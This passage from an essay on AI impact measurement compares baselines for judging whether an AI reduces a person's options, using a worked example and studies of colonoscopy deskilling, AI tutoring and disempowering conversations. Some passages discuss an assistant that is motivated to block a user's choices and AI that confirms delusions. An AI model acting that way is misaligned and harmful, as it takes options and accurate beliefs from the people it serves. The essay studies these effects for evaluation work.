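Under any baseline, the designer has to calculate Ana's level of empowerment, which can take a lot of computation. If she has five possible actions at each step, there are 125 action sequences over three steps and almost 10 million over ten. What else the designer needs depends on the baseline.

The starting-state baseline needs one stored number, and the previous-level baseline needs one that the designer updates at every step.

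The initial inaction baseline needs a model of what happens while the AI does nothing. In the 2018 tests, Krakovna and colleagues used an exact model. In 2020 their agents learned the model by doing nothing and observing the results, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had not yet tried this. The learned model worked about as well as an exact one in those worlds, but it could fail badly for Ana. If the assistant has never been idle when she was about to give up the lease, its model predicts that her empowerment will stay at 4 bits forever. The initial inaction baseline then behaves like the starting-state baseline, and the assistant again has a reason to block her.

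The stepwise baseline requires predicting what would happen if the AI did nothing from every state it reaches, including unusual states it has created. With rollouts, it also requires two forecasts for each action. For 1,000 actions and 100-step rollouts, that is 200,000 predicted steps, compared with 1,000 for the initial inaction baseline. If the world is deterministic, the designer can calculate the rollout from each state once and reuse it.

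A baseline that uses a random or safe default policy requires predicting the effects of the AI's other actions. The absence baseline requires a full world model, including how people would organise their lives without the AI. In a small simulated world, the designer can specify all of this.

### Short horizons

A test has two horizons, and a report should state both. One is how long Ana has to achieve an outcome. Suppose she can achieve 4 of her 16 outcomes within three steps and the other 12 within six. If the assistant blocks eight of the slower ones, she loses 1 bit over six steps, but a three-step measure shows no loss. If it delays two of the faster ones from step three to step four, the three-step measure shows a loss of 1 bit, although she can still achieve all 16 within six.

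The other horizon is how long the comparison continues after the AI's action. Naiff and Goel consider an AI that chooses a whole plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for the same period. Within that period, the comparison works like the initial inaction baseline, so it rewards offsetting, but it misses any later effects. They think this may be a reasonable compromise. Undoing a recent change is often harmless, but people may have built their plans around an older one.

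A designer can measure the effective horizon by moving the lock further into the future until the assistant stops cancelling. Under the initial inaction baseline, suppose that the penalty is 5 units per missing bit at each step, cancelling now costs 1 unit, and the lock would start d steps later and last for ever. The assistant cancels if

5 × γ^d / (1 − γ) > 1.

With γ = 0.9 this holds for delays of up to 37 steps, and with γ = 0.99 it holds for up to 618. If a simulation always puts the lock three steps away, the assistant will cancel with either value of γ, so the test will not show the difference between them.

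### Errors in the model

If a forecast puts Ana's baseline too low, the assistant can take options from her without any measured loss, and if it puts the baseline too high, the assistant has a reason to interfere. Under a decrease-only difference, these errors do not cancel out, and neither does random drift.

Using the same model for both worlds removes some errors. Suppose Ana keeps her lease, the lock reduces her from 16 outcomes to 8, and the model overlooks 4 of the original 16. If the designer takes the baseline from the model but counts her actual outcomes correctly, the measured loss is

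log₂ 12 − log₂ 8 = 0.58 bits.

If both figures come from the model and it omits a quarter of her outcomes in each world, the measured loss is log₂ 12 − log₂ 6 = 1 bit, which is correct.

Planning makes errors worse, because the AI tends to choose actions whose harm the model underestimates. Suppose each of twenty actions would reduce Ana's empowerment by 1 bit, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. On average, the action that looks best will appear to reduce it by only 0.07 bits, well within a tolerance of 0.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and sets of goals, and that the model of human behaviour is especially at risk. Partly for this reason, their robot favours actions with high estimated power but does not always choose the highest.

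To test for this, a designer can give the AI a faulty model, such as one in which the service never locks anything, and then measure Ana's level in the true world.

Estimates from random samples need to be tested in a world where the person's actions have no effect, to expose any upward bias. Suppose the person has five actions and ends up in one of nine positions by chance, whichever action they take. With 20 simulated runs per action, the usual estimate of mutual information averages about 0.2 bits, although the true value is zero.

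### At least two reference policies

The reference policy can determine whether a result counts as a loss or a gain. Suppose a trained assistant always enrols Ana and forgets to cancel one time in five. Since she has given up the lease, her average level at t = 4 is 2.8 bits. With an idle assistant, she would have 3 bits. With a random assistant that enrols her half the time and then cancels half of those enrolments, she would average 2.75 bits. The trained assistant leaves her 0.2 bits worse off than the idle one and 0.05 bits better off than the random one, so a report that compared it only with the random assistant would make it look helpful.

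*Task Success Is Not Enough* shows how to check this kind of dependence. It rescored the stored runs under three rules that were more permissive about which changes to count. The share of runs with an unauthorised change was 15.2 per cent under the original rule and between 7.6 and 15.2 per cent under the others. The ranking of the models changed less, with rank correlations of at least 0.83 with the original. The conclusion that some models are much more careful than others is therefore more secure than any single rate.

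Rescoring stored runs takes little compute, but it shows only how the result depends on the reference policy. To find out whether the AI would behave differently, the designer has to repeat the planning or training with each reference policy.

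## Estimating the baseline for real people

Outside a simulator, nobody can observe Ana's year both with and without the AI. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI has reduced people's abilities therefore needs a substitute for the comparison world. It could be the same people before the AI arrived, other people who never had it, or the same people after it is taken away. Each is a choice of baseline, though studies seldom describe it that way.

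The earlier case of fading skills shows how much the choice matters. Leaving the lease aside, Ana starts with 4 bits. After a year she has 5 bits while the assistant is working, but only 3 when it is off. Similar people who never had the assistant still have 4.

| What the evaluator compares | Levels | Apparent effect | Nearest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana with the assistant, and Ana before it arrived | 5 and 4 bits | Gain of 1 bit | Starting state |
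| Ana just after withdrawal, and Ana before it arrived | 3 and 4 bits | Loss of 1 bit | Starting state |
| Ana with the assistant, and people who never had it | 5 and 4 bits | Gain of 1 bit | Absence |
| Ana just after withdrawal, and people who never had it | 3 and 4 bits | Loss of 1 bit | Absence |
| Ana with the assistant, and Ana just after withdrawal | 5 and 3 bits | Gain of 2 bits | Stepwise inaction |

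The last comparison makes the tool look best, and this effect grows as Ana's own skills decay. A control group comes closest to the absence baseline because its members know they don't have the tool and can arrange something else. If each of them had hired a helper worth 1 bit, the third row would show no gain and the fourth would show a loss of 2 bits.

The studies of doctors and students below measured skill or performance, such as finding growths in the bowel or passing an exam, rather than empowerment in bits. Skill and performance are only part of empowerment, because what people can bring about also depends on their money, their rights, other people and the tools within reach. A doctor whose unaided skill fades may be able to do as much as before for as long as the AI is available. A student may learn more with an AI and still have no say in whether to use it.

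### Doctors before and after

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025; reviewed by Zhou, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*) measures the share of colonoscopies in which 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post. At the end of 2021, their four Polish centres introduced an AI that detects polyps during the examination. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned to use it or not.

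| Examinations | With an adenoma found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before the AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after it arrived | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| With the AI, after it arrived | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

The main finding compares the first two rows, so the reference is the starting state. Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, and HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the study was retrospective and observational, as The Hospitalist notes, and patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the AI was introduced. The analysis accounted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out other changes that winter, such as in the doctors' workload or the patients' reasons for coming.

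Similar centres without the AI would have helped. An evaluator could then subtract their change from the change at the centres that had it:

effect = (after − before, with exposure to AI) − (after − before, without exposure)

If detection had also fallen by 3 points at the other centres, the AI would account for only 3 of the 6 points. If detection there had risen by 2 points, the AI would account for 8. This method, called difference-in-differences, still uses the recorded starting level but no longer requires the assumption that people would have stayed at that level.

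The third row shows how another reference changes the conclusion. With the AI, detection was 2.9 points higher than when the same doctors worked unaided in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than the doctors' rate before the AI arrived. Either difference could be due to chance, so the study does not establish that patients were better or worse off with the AI. It does give fairly good evidence that patients examined without the AI were worse off than before it arrived.

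### Students with and without access

A before-and-after comparison can overstate the harm an AI does to people whose abilities are declining anyway, and understate the harm it does to students, who are supposed to improve.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in final form in 2025, avoids this by using students without access as the baseline. It involved nearly a thousand high-school students in maths classes. Some had a tutor that resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others had one with instructions designed to protect learning. The tutors covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum. While students had access, the ordinary tutor raised their performance by 48 per cent and the protective one by 127 per cent. After access ended, students who had used the ordinary tutor did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had access. The protective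 version largely avoided this loss.

The experiment applied two of the comparisons in Ana's table, and they gave opposite results for the same tutor. The second comparison also supports a stronger claim than the Polish study does, because both groups took the same lessons at the same time. But it measures what students could do soon after losing the tool, before they had time to catch up.

Measuring the students against their own starting level might have hidden the harm. Suppose all students started at 40 points, those without access finished at 60, and users of the ordinary tutor finished 17 per cent lower, at about 50. In a before-and-after comparison, the tutor would appear to have raised scores by about 10 points, although its users learned only half as much as they would have without it.

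Other trials with a control group have found gains. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, assigned 334 university students to a textbook alone or a textbook with an AI tutor. Access to the tutor raised test results by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first. Both experiments compared access with no access, so the baseline doesn't explain why their results differ. The students' age, the subject and the tutors also differed.

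What the control group gets matters more in *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor during remedial maths sessions gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year compared with students in the usual sessions. The site achieves about the same without the tutor, so the AI seems to have added little. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* measures the AI's contribution directly by giving more than 6,000 pupils the same maths software, with or without AI support, and testing them a week later. This is the closest a school trial comes to an inaction baseline, because the control group has everything except the AI support.

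Comparing heavy users with light users does not match any of these baselines. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 pupils in which those who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The more motivated pupils may have practised more, and might have scored higher even without the tutor.

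### Two university trials with opposite results

The same researcher, Jing Liu, also ran a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026). The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half of the instructors to add an AI study assistant to their course sites. Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered students' final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and their recorded participation in online course activities by 0.90. Across all courses, the researchers estimated that access lowered grades by 0.29 standard deviations, but this result is less statistically certain.

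Only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever used the assistant. If the whole effect had come through them, each would have lost

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations,

enough to take an average student to the bottom 1 per cent of the class. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that such large effects from a tool that hardly anyone used are not credible, and points out that the trial tested access, not use.

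Access could still affect students who did not use the assistant. An official AI on the course site might make them feel freer to use other AI tools, or lead the instructor to offer less help. These effects count under the absence baseline but not under an inaction baseline. However, with only 15 instructors in each group, differences in how they taught and marked could also produce a sizeable gap. The trial is stronger evidence that introducing the assistant this way did not help than that it caused the harm the figures suggest. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, as saying that it produced no clear findings. The university has held off on a wider release.

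By contrast, a larger trial found a benefit from AI. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, such as role-play exercises and coaches that ask questions instead of giving answers. They randomly assigned 55 classes with 7,200 students to start using the tools at once or a term later, and compared how much each class's results changed from its earlier ones. The tools raised scores in supervised exams without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The trial detected no change in engagement or satisfaction.

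The tools and the way instructors introduced them may well explain the difference between the trials, but neither trial had a baseline without AI. The Maryland students had other AI tools, and the larger trial accepted a proposal only if it went beyond the AI that students already used, so allowing ChatGPT for homework did not qualify. Both trials therefore estimate the effect of adding one more AI tool. A student might learn more with the instructor's coach than with ChatGPT alone, and still learn less than she would have if neither existed.

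### Counting conversations without a comparison world

An evaluator can also directly examine what an AI does to people, without a control group. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They define disempowerment in terms of people's beliefs, values and actions, but a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. A severe case might be an AI that confirms a delusion about a government plot, or a person who hands over most decisions to it.

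| What the ratings found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or to distort actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that the person had actually adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the person had actually taken a distorted action | 0.018% |
| Signs that the person was severely vulnerable | About 1 in 300 |

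At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate (0.076 per cent) would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. The measured rates of actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never come back to mention it. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this is a lenient test for counts of severe cases, since a case rated one level too high or too low would still pass.

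This approach can detect the harm done by a lie, which the studies of skill cannot. The evaluator can also apply it to people's ordinary use of an AI, and it still works when everyone has an AI.

The ratings cannot show whether the AI caused the harm. The definition calls an interaction disempowering if it moves the person towards false beliefs or towards judgements and actions that conflict with her values, which implies a comparison with where she was before. The ratings, however, assess the content of the conversation. For example, a man may already believe that his neighbours are spying on him, and his AI assistant may agree. Without the AI, he might have found the same agreement in an online forum, or a friend might have talked him out of the belief. The rating is the same in both cases, although the AI made a difference only in the second.

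The rates also leave out conversations in which the AI corrected a false belief, so they count losses but not gains. The definition covers outcomes, not capacities, so Ana's drop to 3 unaided bits would not count by itself. A slow loss spread over hundreds of harmless conversations would not be detectable in any one of them.

Comparisons over time have the same baseline problem. In conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any model, because the mix of people giving feedback or users' trust in AI may also have changed.

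### When the control group has AI too

A control group resembles a world without AI only if its members, and the people around them, do without it. Let t be the share of the group with access who use AI, c the share of the control group who do, and d the loss that use causes each user. The trial then measures

(t − c) × d.

If using AI reduces each user's empowerment by 1 bit, and 90 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other use it, the measured loss is 0.2 bits. As AI spreads and c approaches t, the measured loss approaches zero, even if each user loses as much as before.

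Dividing by t − c recovers d if access affects people only through their own use. The result can be badly wrong, as in the Maryland figures, where the same correction produced the loss of 2.5 standard deviations per user.

No correction recovers losses that fall on both groups. Employers may expect everyone to work at the speed of people with AI, schools may stop teaching a skill, and the human helpers Ana might have hired may leave the trade. If such changes cost everyone s bits, the loss compared with a world without AI is

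t × d + s.

With s = 0.5 and the figures above, that is 1.4 bits, of which the trial measures 0.2. A trial that assigns whole schools or towns can measure part of s if the effect stays within each school or town, but not the part that comes from a national job market.

Contamination can also affect research that isn't about AI. *What's Old Is New* (2026) compares small-group tutorials with ordinary teaching in a ten-week probability course. The control students handed in graded homework, and staff advised them not to use AI for it but did not prevent it. If some used it anyway and learned less from their homework as a result, part of the tutorials' advantage is due to AI use in the control group.

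In medical trials of AI, the control group may be the same doctors working without it on a different day. Earlier trials found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, suggested to Healthcare in Europe that the unaided examinations in those trials may have differed from ordinary practice without AI. If regular use of the AI had made the doctors less attentive when working without it, the measured benefit would have included making up for a loss the AI had caused, as in the last row of Ana's table.

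### What remains possible

In a staggered introduction, the evaluator randomly decides who gets a tool first, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group until they get it too. Li, Bray and colleagues showed that this is practical on a large scale. They recruited classes in three successive terms so that the analysis could allow for students' changing use of AI. But every instructor in their control group adopted AI the next term, which ended the comparison. The design can therefore reveal a loss that appears within a term, but not one that takes five years. People who know that a tool is coming may also stop making other arrangements, and so no longer behave as they would in a world without it.

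Joint withdrawal removes all AI from a group for a time. The nearest example is a small study reported by UMass Amherst, in which the economist Christian Rojas encouraged the 29 students in one section of a course to use AI tools and barred the 28 in another from using them. Exam scores and final grades did not measurably differ. With groups of that size, though, the margin of error is about 0.5 standard deviations either way, so the study could not have reliably detected effects as large as those in the two bigger university trials. The ban also covered only one course and could not undo what the students had already learned, or failed to learn, with AI.

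The length of a withdrawal determines what it measures. On the first day Ana has 3 bits, which is her empowerment in an outage. After six months, if she has regained her skills, she has 4, which is closer to what she would have had without the assistant. An evaluator should report both, along with how long the recovery took. Even a long withdrawal cannot bring back a trade that has disappeared, and it may harm participants if everyone around them keeps using AI.

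Before a tool spreads, an evaluator can record what people can do without it. The Polish study was possible only because the centres had results from the months before the AI arrived, and Li, Bray and colleagues required at least one earlier term of results from every class. People also need to take the assessments without AI, so Li, Bray and colleagues dropped ten sets of results because students could have used it during the exams. An evaluator could measure empowerment more directly than with a single exam score by listing outcomes that matter to the people concerned, such as appealing against a decision, changing provider or doing their job during an outage, and testing which of these they can bring about with the AI on and with it off.
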